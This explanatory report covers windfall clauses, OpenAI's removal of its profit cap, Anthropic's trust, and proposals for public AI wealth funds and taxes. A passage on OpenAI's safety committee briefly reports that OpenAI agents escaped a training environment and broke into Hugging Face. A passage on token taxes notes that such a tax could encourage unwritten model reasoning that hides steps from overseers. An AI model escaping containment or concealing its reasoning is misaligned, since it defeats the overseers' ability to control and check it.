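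Now suppose that the firms promise to donate a share *p* of the prize, and that *d* measures how much they dislike the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*). This factor is less than 1 whenever *d* is below 1, so the clause makes losing less painful relative to winning, and the winner chooses more safety.

For example, if the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, its safety without a clause is 0.2 / 0.5, a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. If *d* is 0.3 and the firms pledge about 68% of the prize, enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader becomes fully safe. The leader benefits because it trades a 40% chance of a prize worth 1 for a certain prize worth about 0.8 to it after the donation. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.64.

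Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each firm compares a race in which everyone has joined with one in which nobody has. In their baseline case, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead would both pledge the entire windfall if *d* is at most about 0.4. Firms will accept a cause they like less when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors or greater enmity, since they have more to gain from making it safe. Firms that learn their positions after signing rarely wish they had no clause. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway, because it gives up money and gets nothing in return.

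In the model, the clause reduces risky racing and often removes it, but the pledges that achieve this are far larger than those in the 2020 proposal. Under the proposal's illustrative brackets, a firm that earns 2% of gross world product would give away 10.5% of its profit. In the example above, that share raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 40% to 43%. To get the strong results, firms would have to promise most or all of their winnings, and it is much harder to believe that their investors would agree to that. Every serious competitor, in China as well as the United States, would also have to sign and trust the others to pay.

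A second model suggests that it matters who receives the money. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who must each decide when to deploy a very powerful system. A catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so the prospect of a larger one doesn't make either player more willing to go second. Tan finds that giving the player who goes second a large enough share of the prize can remove the pressure to deploy early. A donation to a cause that the loser doesn't care about would presumably leave that pressure in place. Bova and colleagues get their result from charitable gifts because they assume that the losing firms value the gifts too.

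### What if the winner controls the donations?

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that assumption. It argues that in practice the chief executive of the winning firm would decide where the donations went. Without a clause, a founder who owns 10% of a company gets 10% of the profits to spend freely. With a clause that takes half of the profits, the founder keeps only 5% but also directs the donated 50% to favoured causes. A founder with strong political views might easily prefer the second arrangement, and so have more reason to win the race.

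A windfall clause looks worse to executives at the losing companies. They probably own shares in the winner through ordinary investments, and the clause would reduce what those shares earn them. They would also have to watch a competitor spend trillions on causes they might detest.

Bova and colleagues use the same value of *d* for the winner and the losers. Suppose instead that the winner values the donations as much as its own profit, because it controls them, and that the losers dislike the donations as much as they dislike the winner's profit. Then every payoff is the same as it would be without a clause, and even a 100% pledge makes the race no safer. If the losers dislike the winner's causes more than they dislike its profit, the clause makes the race more dangerous.

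One commenter replied that every distributor outlined in the 2020 proposal is independent of the developer. The essay's author answered that no firm, to the author's knowledge, had set up such a binding trust, and that if one did, the firm's managers would have a great deal of say over its design. The 2020 proposal leaves some room for this, since it suggests letting firms influence the spending to win their support. Board oversight would probably stop a chief executive from spending the money on personal luxuries, but not from funding an opera house instead of mosquito nets.

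The objection is a good one against a loosely drafted clause. It is much weaker if all the firms name the same beneficiaries in advance and leave themselves no discretion, as the essay itself proposes. Equal cash payments to everyone would meet these conditions best. A fund run by experts would meet them less well, because the firms could fight over who appoints the experts.

### Investors, accountants and the wrong target

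Given two equally promising AI companies, an investor will prefer the one that hasn't promised to give away its largest profits. The clause might therefore move capital from the more public-spirited firm to its rival. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the firm could pay the distributor in shares instead of cash, and then raise new money by selling a superior class of shares with first claim on any windfall. This protects new investors, although the firm may have to amend its charter and existing shareholders still bear the cost. Bova and colleagues require every competitor to sign, which leaves investors no unbound competitor to choose instead, but also means that a single refusal stops the clause from taking effect for anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it can't avoid such bad incentives.

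Firms that have signed could also try to hide their profits. They would gain little by moving profits to a subsidiary, because the contract can cover the whole corporate group. Paying everything out to shareholders first would be illegal, since a company must account for its debts before it pays dividends. Selling the valuable AI system to a firm that hasn't signed wouldn't help either, because the proceeds would count as profit.

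Deferral is harder to prevent. A company can spend its income on new data centres year after year and report modest profits while it becomes extremely powerful. Some of that spending is legitimate investment, which a contract can't easily distinguish from evasion. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the company's stock market value, which managers are less willing to depress, but the company might then owe money in a year when it had made no profit. They also acknowledge that a company with profits on this scale would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might defeat or corrupt whoever tried to enforce the contract. They suggest, among other precautions, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

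A more fundamental objection is that profit is not a harm, so there is no reason to put a price on it. A firm that safely cured cancer and made a fortune would pay billions, while a reckless firm that caused a disaster before it made any money would pay nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply in part that the clause makes firms bear some of the costs that their innovations impose on others. That isn't very convincing, because the payment doesn't vary with those costs. A better defense is that the clause shares luck, while legal liability puts a price on harm. Tan treats the two as complements, with liability making unsafe deployment more expensive and a shared prize making it less important to be first. The clause might also discourage innovation, but it takes at most half of any additional dollar of profit, and only at profit levels that hardly anyone plans for.

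### Has anyone signed?

As of December 2026, no AI company has announced signing a windfall clause. The most similar arrangement is OpenAI's profit cap, which limited what its early investors could earn, but it worked through the company's ownership structure rather than a contract with an outside distributor.

No firm has signed in more than six years, which is evidence against the claim that signing is in firms' own interests. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the models require all firms to join at once and no one has organised that. But the cheapest time to sign has probably passed, because a company that tells investors it is about to transform the world economy would find it hard to argue to a Delaware judge that windfall profits are a remote possibility.

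### What the hospital would get

Even if every company had signed a windfall clause, the hospital network would receive nothing today, because a firm pays only after its profits pass the threshold. After that, the network might receive a grant for security staff or better equipment. O'Keefe and colleagues say their proposal shares the profits from advanced AI but not control over it. If a firm paid in stock, the stock would be non-voting.

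The development-goals fund could spend its money on access to AI systems, and the firm might count donated access towards what it owes. But the firm would still decide which models to offer and whom to trust with them.

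## What happened to profit caps and charitable ownership at AI companies?

OpenAI's profit cap was stricter than a windfall clause, because everything above the investors' maximum return belonged to a charity. In October 2025 the company removed the cap and gave the charity ordinary shares instead.

### The cap of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which each investor or employee would agree to a maximum return and any returns above that would belong to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

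The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those members couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed papers that opened with a boxed warning that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

The well-known 100-fold limit applied only to the first round of investors. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in that round and that later investors would have different caps. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. OpenAI never published the later caps.

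These lower caps could soon have limited investors' returns. If an investor accepted a sixfold cap in October 2024, when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, their return would reach the cap at a valuation of about $940 billion, ignoring any new shares. OpenAI was worth $840 billion by February 2026.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in under four years. In December 2024 the company proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit would give up control and fund work in health, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the plan including a former employee, put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about 9–19% of the company. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened,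 OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but the caps would still be removed.

OpenAI's main defence is that it needed the money. The company says in *Our structure* that the new form lets it raise capital and attract staff. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Four months after completing it, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The capped company had also raised a lot, including over $13 billion from Microsoft, according to The Decoder, but nothing close to $110 billion.

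Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter to staff, writing that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. This is only partly convincing. If competition keeps profits ordinary, a cap costs investors nothing and they have no reason to want it gone. Their insistence on removing it suggests that they thought extraordinary profits were still possible, which is the case the cap was meant for. But competition does make a cap harder to keep, because an investor who dislikes it can invest in a rival.

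In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) also said it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to do so, and it rejected a petition against the restructuring.

### What the charity got in exchange

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

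Two simplified arrangements illustrate what the charity gained and lost. In the first, investors and staff may take the first $1 trillion a company pays out, and a charity gets everything above that. In the second, the charity owns 26% of the same company. Both assume that the company eventually pays out its whole valuation.

| Valuation | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
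|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the same at a valuation of about $1.35 trillion. If the valuations in the table were the only possible outcomes, the cap would be worth more on average as long as the higher one had more than a 4.6% chance. A charity might reasonably prefer the shares anyway, because its first $130 billion can probably do more good per dollar than its fourth trillion. With shares, it can also spend the money sooner. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), emphasised that the nonprofit now had a way to obtain major resources before AGI arrives.

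The warrant makes up some of the difference at very high valuations. In the example, it pays only on value above $5 trillion. At $10 trillion, the capped company would owe its charity $9 trillion, while the 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. Even a very large warrant couldn't raise the charity's total above $6.3 trillion. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the real OpenAI because it hasn't disclosed the old caps or the number of shares the warrant covers.

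A shareholder's percentage stake also shrinks when the company sells new shares. A holder of 26% who bought no shares in the February 2026 round would have ended up with about 22.6%, though of a much more valuable company.

So the public gets more than before if OpenAI does moderately well, and probably less if it does extraordinarily well. The argument from luck would support the opposite arrangement.

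### The second promise

The nonprofit was also supposed to overrule the business when profit conflicted with safety. The attorneys general focused heavily on this role in their conditions.

Under the California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission.

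The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. It also says that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Delaware's voters therefore elect the official who represents beneficiaries worldwide. Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's list sets a minimum amount that the foundation must give away.

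Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued over OpenAI's departure from its original structure. A jury rejected his $150 billion case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That leaves the attorneys general as the most plausible enforcers.

Not For Private Gain considers the outcome much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than the old structure. The mission used to come before profit in every decision. Now it has to come first only in decisions about safety and security, so directors may weigh shareholders' returns when they decide, for example, which laws to lobby for. The nonprofit has also lost its special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, but Fortune (2025) reported that it now covers AGI models and runs until 2032.

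### Can a charity vote to lower its own share price?

Suppose the safety committee considers holding back a model for six months and expects the delay to cut the share price by 10%. The foundation had about $140 billion in shares at the end of 2025, so it would lose about $14 billion that it could have spent on medical research.

Directors must ignore shareholders' interests, and the foundation is a shareholder. But the foundation also exists to benefit humanity, so a sincere director could easily decide that $14 billion of medical research serves the mission. This argument would fail if the model were clearly likely to cause a catastrophe, since the harm would far outweigh the lost grants. The decision is harder if the model has a small and disputed chance of doing serious harm. The financial loss would then be much easier to see than the danger, and I expect it would influence some votes.

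Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant makes this worse, because it rewards the foundation for a tenfold rise within a fixed time. The concern is fair, although the old cap also gave the nonprofit a large financial interest in extreme success. In the example above, the capped charity gets nothing at $500 billion but $4 trillion at $5 trillion. However, the old claim had no deadline, so a delay might only have postponed the money, whereas a delay now could push the rise past the warrant's expiry.

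The directors' other roles add to the problem. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the second director to serve only the foundation, joined about six weeks before the deadline in the California agreement. The review also cites court documents showing that Altman holds over $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to examine his dealings before OpenAI goes public.

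Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. That slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. But most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of the people who forced his return had money at stake in the company, which supports Weissman's conclusion.

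The committee faced a more recent test in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a training environment, broke into Hugging Face in the case described earlier. California's attorney general is investigating. Eight months before the break-in, Not For Private Gain had warned that part-time directors couldn't supervise a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts. The California agreement lets the foundation call on the company's employees, but it doesn't require the committee to have its own staff.

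A public share offering could reduce the conflict. The foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock, so it could gradually sell its ordinary shares, invest the proceeds elsewhere and keep control. Voting for a delay would then cut its own budget less. But the foundation would miss any later rise in the share price, and the directors it appoints would be easier to remove, because other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the company's board in a year by a two-thirds vote.

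### What the foundation has spent

Selling shares would also give the foundation cash, which it has had little of until recently. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* traces the nonprofit's spending through its tax filings. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit company took over most of the staff. In 2024, the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million.

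The foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a newer filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. That includes $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, presumably the warrant. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or $1 for every $4,000 it held. Nearly all of that money went to 208 American nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

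The foundation's spending has since grown quickly. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, though Fortune (2026) noted that the foundation had given no time frame. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved grants of that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, a spokesperson said in Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026).

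A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would be over $8 billion in this case, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. A slow start is reasonable for a charity that became rich a year ago, in shares that don't yet trade publicly, but there is no deadline by which to judge whether it is late.

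Little of the money so far is aimed at poor countries. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits, all in the United States. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes a larger programme that provides over $125 million for scientific datasets. Researchers anywhere may benefit from the datasets, and patients abroad may eventually benefit from any treatments that result.

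The hospital network might do better under the $25 billion commitment, since Taylor mentions hospitals among the institutions that need protection. The foundation can also use OpenAI's models and staff for free when it reasonably needs them for its mission. It could use them to find and fix flaws in hospital software without giving the hospitals direct access to a dangerous model.

### Anthropic separates the money from the votes

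Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. Converge Digest treats the trust and OpenAI's new structure as parts of the same shift towards mixed ownership, but they differ in that Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lose no money by choosing directors who would accept a costly delay. Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first trustees.

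The trust has weaknesses of its own. It elects directors but has no committee that can halt a release, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Because Anthropic is an ordinary public benefit corporation, its directors formally have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider profit in a safety decision.

Anthropic relies on individuals to share money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations.

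These pledges work like a fixed shareholding. If the people who made them owned 15% of the company and gave away 80% of that, charities would receive 12% of the company's value, whatever its valuation, before matching. That could be a huge sum, but the donors choose the causes and the timing, and outside investors have promised nothing. The donors also have a milder version of the OpenAI Foundation's problem, because a founder who wants to fund malaria prevention has a charitable reason to want a high share price.

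Since the recapitalisation, OpenAI, like Anthropic, has had no obligation to distribute profits above a threshold.

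## What would public ownership or taxation of AI companies change?

A government can legally require AI companies to share benefits that they have declined to promise by contract. In 2026, American politicians and AI executives made several proposals for sharing these benefits, including a tax paid in company stock, a voluntary gift of stock, and higher taxes on companies or their investors. The largest proposal would raise hundreds of times as much as the smallest. The proposals would also give the state different reasons to regulate AI strictly or lightly.

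### Half of every large AI company

The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June. A company with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI would have to give the Treasury half of its stock. AI sales include those from data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds company shares and spends or pays out the returns.

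The company would have to pay in new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and hand them over. The company would lose no cash, but each existing share would represent half as large a stake. Companies just over the threshold would not get a lower rate, so if a robot maker worth $4 billion raised its sales from $199 million to $201 million, its owners would lose $2 billion.

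The company would also have to give the public a matching share for every share it issued later, including shares it pays to staff, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the public owns half. If it sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, it is worth $110 billion and the public's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors won't pay $10 billion for shares worth less than that, so the existing private owners bear the cost, and their holding falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. In effect, these owners give the public half of any new money the company raises. Frontier developers raise money constantly, so the bill would probably slow them down, and Sanders wants the public to have the power to do that.

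An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists provided by the Senate majority leader (four seats) and the Speaker of the House (three). No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from removal, so this last protection may not be enforceable.

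Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. According to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), it had one sponsor in mid-August and hadn't advanced since going to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

### Would everyone get $1,000?

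Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the country's roughly 343 million residents.

The $7 trillion is less certain. It implies that the companies covered are worth $14 trillion in total. Private investors value OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, so half of OpenAI would supply only about 6% of the fund. Most of the rest would presumably come from chipmakers and the owners of data centres. The estimate also uses current valuations, but investors would probably pay less for a company that had to match every new share and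 whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, but fast-growing technology companies usually pay little or nothing in dividends. To pay the fund $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount. The total of $700 billion would exceed the roughly $630 billion that the entire S&P 500 paid in 2024. The bill neither requires nor forbids the sale of the fund's shares. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, the public's stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and the public would lose the votes attached to the shares sold.

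Payments would also rise and fall with share prices. If AI shares lost half their value and stayed there, each person would get about $510. Because the bill averages the fund's value over the year, a crash halfway through would cut that year's payment only to about $765, and the full reduction would come a year later. As half-owner, the federal government would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, although the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares. Sanders's office says instead that the companies would bear the losses. If Congress had used the money for health care, it would have to find the missing $175 billion elsewhere.

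### What oil funds do differently

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska saves part of its oil royalties in a fund worth over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The state draws about 5% of the fund's average value each year, or roughly $6,000 per resident, but uses most of the money for its budget. As a result, the 2025 dividend was only $1,000, compared with $3,284 in 2022. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, helps pay for the national budget and sends no cheques. Sanders's bill would leave Congress the same choice between cheques and public services, so people might not receive $1,000 even if the fund met its target.

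Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too unlike the industries behind these funds for the comparison to work. An oil field under the sea belongs to the state before anyone drills, and it can't move abroad. Norway can therefore tax oil profits at 78%. It also covers a similar share of exploration costs through deductions and refunds, so companies still find drilling worthwhile. Sanders would take half of AI companies without covering half of their spending.

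Sanders argues that AI is also a public resource because developers built it from humanity's books, code and conversations. This argument from contribution supports some payment to the public, but developers also spent a lot of private money, and neither the bill nor his summary explains why the public's share should be 50%.

The oil funds are also diversified. When the oil price falls, Norway still has income from thousands of foreign companies, whereas Sanders's fund would hold only AI businesses. That would make its payments less reliable, but if AI companies grew rich by replacing workers, the fund would pay more when people most needed another income.

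### A gift of 1 to 5 percent

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder noted that the paper didn't explain where the fund's money would come from.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, citing the Financial Times, later reported that OpenAI had discussed donating 1% to 5% of its shares. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation received 26%. The table applies Sanders's 5% annual payout to each possible fund.

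| What the fund holds | Value | Annual payout | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all the companies covered, on Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| The same, after share prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 |
| The same, after a 78% fall like the Nasdaq's in 2000–2002 | $1.54 trillion | $77 billion | $224 |
| 5% of all the companies covered | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
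| 5% of OpenAI | $42.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.20 |
| 1% of OpenAI | $8.5 billion | $425 million | $1.24 |

OpenAI wants other developers to give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated that they would. If they don't, the annual dividend for each American might be about the price of a sandwich.

President Trump likes the idea of public stakes. In June he told reporters he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Unlike Sanders, he was discussing stakes that companies would give voluntarily. His administration had already taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, whose shares then rose by nearly 400% in under a year. The government acquired that stake under the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes chipmakers, but Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as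 its latest investor* (2026) reported that a deal with AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress.

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" to win favour with the administration than a way to benefit the public. The news came days after Washington delayed one of OpenAI's models. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. The timing doesn't prove this, particularly as Altman had raised the idea the year before. But shareholders could sensibly give up 5% of the company if they thought doing so would prevent a delay that would cost them 10%.

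In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but The Center Square found that none existed by June 2026. The talks with OpenAI were still very preliminary in July. As of December, no AI developer has announced a transfer of shares to the government.

### Taxing profits, gains or tokens

The government already has something like a stake in every profitable American company. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury takes $21 of each $100 of taxable profit and leaves $79 for shareholders. A 5% shareholder is entitled to about $4 of that $79. If a company pays the full rate and eventually distributes its profits, a 5% public stake, OpenAI's largest reported offer, would raise about as much as increasing the tax rate from 21% to 25%. The 50% stake Sanders proposed would bring the public's total share of profits to about 60%.

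Public ownership and taxation differ mainly in timing and control. Shares have value as soon as investors expect profits, and the government can sell them or vote with them, while a profit tax raises no money until the company reports a profit, which could take years. But Congress can raise or lower a tax without taking anyone's property or managing a portfolio of shares.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers taxes, at least as a way to pay for income support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments might need to provide a basic income, which they could fund with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments of their own.

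Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of an AI wealth fund, but this overstates the company's position. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay, has separate plans for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level. It mentions wealth funds and equity sharing only for the unprecedented level, and only as possibilities. For unemployment of about 5%, it would let existing capital accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds.

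A capital gains tax would reach founders and early investors who made fortunes from AI, but many of them could avoid it for a long time by keeping their shares. They owe nothing until they sell, and if they die first, American law doesn't tax their heirs on gains from before they inherited. The United States also generally doesn't tax foreign investors on gains from American shares. A tax on company profits is harder for shareholders to avoid, though it raises nothing from a company that makes a loss.

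A token tax would collect money even from a company that makes a loss. The provider would pay a small amount for each token, or word fragment, that its model read or wrote. Providers already count tokens to bill their customers, so the tax would be easy to calculate. They would probably pass much of it on to those customers. If a provider passed on a tax equal to 10% of the price, a monthly bill of $18 would rise to $19.80, a difference that matters much more in Ethiopia than in California. The tax would also be the same for a token that helps to design a drug as for one in a birthday poem.

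Taxing tokens could also affect safety. People who run open-weight models on their own machines buy no tokens, so the tax would encourage users to leave hosted models, which providers can monitor. If the tax counted the tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers, developers would have a reason to make models reason without writing their steps down, which would leave overseers less to read. A tax on the provider's revenue would avoid this second problem, but it would still encourage users to leave hosted models.

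None of these taxes had become law in the United States by December 2026. Amodei tied his proposed tax to job losses on a scale that hasn't yet happened.

### Paying only Americans

Sanders states in his bill's findings that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the bill reserves the money for people in the United States. A Nigerian novelist whose books helped to train a model would receive nothing. If the fund divided $350 billion equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $42. If it paid only the roughly 800 million people below the World Bank's current extreme poverty line of $3 a day, each would get about $430.

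Some foreign investors would lose money under the bill. SoftBank owns shares in OpenAI, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in American chipmakers. Half the value of those holdings would go to the US Treasury.

National funds usually exclude foreigners, and OpenAI's version would pay only American citizens. Of the proposals described so far, a token tax has the best chance of helping other countries, because a government could tax customers' AI use in its own country without owning a share of any American company. But if people and firms in a poor country spent $50 million a year on hosted AI, a 10% tax would raise only $5 million, and the hospital network would pay more for its models. The US government might also retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

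Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes instead that private companies develop AGI under the host government's regulation and that people and institutions in any country be able to buy their shares. Bostrom thinks wide ownership would give other countries a stake in the project's success and make them less inclined to sabotage it or start a rival. The plan takes nothing from existing owners, which makes it far easier to adopt than a 50% tax. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which could put part of the plan into practice without a treaty.

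But selling people shares isn't a transfer, because a person who pays $100 gets shares worth $100. The shares can still be useful insurance for someone whose job AI may take, since they might rise as wages fell. Selling shares also favours people with savings. A Norwegian already owns part of the AI industry through the national fund, while a farmer in Malawi has nothing to invest. To reach that farmer, somebody would have to give shares away or pay for them, perhaps through a development bank that held them on behalf of poor countries. Even then, the host government could tax foreign owners' shares or dilute them, as Sanders proposes.

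### Owner and regulator at once

When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in that decision.

The larger the public's stake, the more it would lose from safety restrictions that lower AI companies' value. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with 5% of the shares would lose about $4 billion on paper, which is very small compared with annual federal revenue of over $5 trillion. Under Sanders's plan, a safety rule that cut all AI share prices by 10% would reduce the annual payment by about $100 per person, or $400 for a family of four, and opponents would use that loss to argue against the rule.

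Alaska's experience suggests that voters would care if their dividend were cut. Governor Bill Walker cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016 to help close a budget gap. Two years later he dropped his re-election campaign, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full payment.

Governments can also come to protect an industry that pays them. American tobacco companies agreed in 1998 to settle state lawsuits by making large annual payments to the states for the cost of treating smokers. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict over "light" cigarettes, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Many state attorneys general then asked for a smaller bond, because their states needed the company to stay solvent.

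Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure these companies never fail. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing an AI company, but it can't stop a later Congress from doing so with other money.

Sanders argues that ownership would make AI safer, because the commission could use its votes to block harmful decisions. With half the votes, it could defeat any proposal that needed a majority. It would often have more than half of the votes cast, since other shareholders rarely all take part. It would also place representatives on each company's board, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit without shareholders being able to sue them. These powers would partly address the conflict of interest, because the people casting the votes would have a duty to promote safety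 and no duty to maximise the dividend.

A government doesn't need shares to stop a dangerous release, however. Amodei's essay proposes that outside experts test powerful models and that the government be able to block any with unacceptable risks. Board seats would help the government learn what happens before a release. A director could learn months before a regulator that a company was using a dangerous model internally or cutting its security budget. But directors could use their position to speed a project up. A president who wanted faster AI development could choose the most enthusiastic candidates from the congressional lists.

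The commission would also own half of every major American developer, so it would have little to gain from one of them beating another. This could help slow a race. American Action Forum warns that common ownership might weaken competition, because the commission's representatives would have the same goals at every company. Sanders tried to prevent this by forbidding the commission to vote its shares in any way that coordinates how rival companies compete. That rule might also stop it from voting for a six-month safety delay at every company. If it imposed the delay at only one, the others would move ahead.

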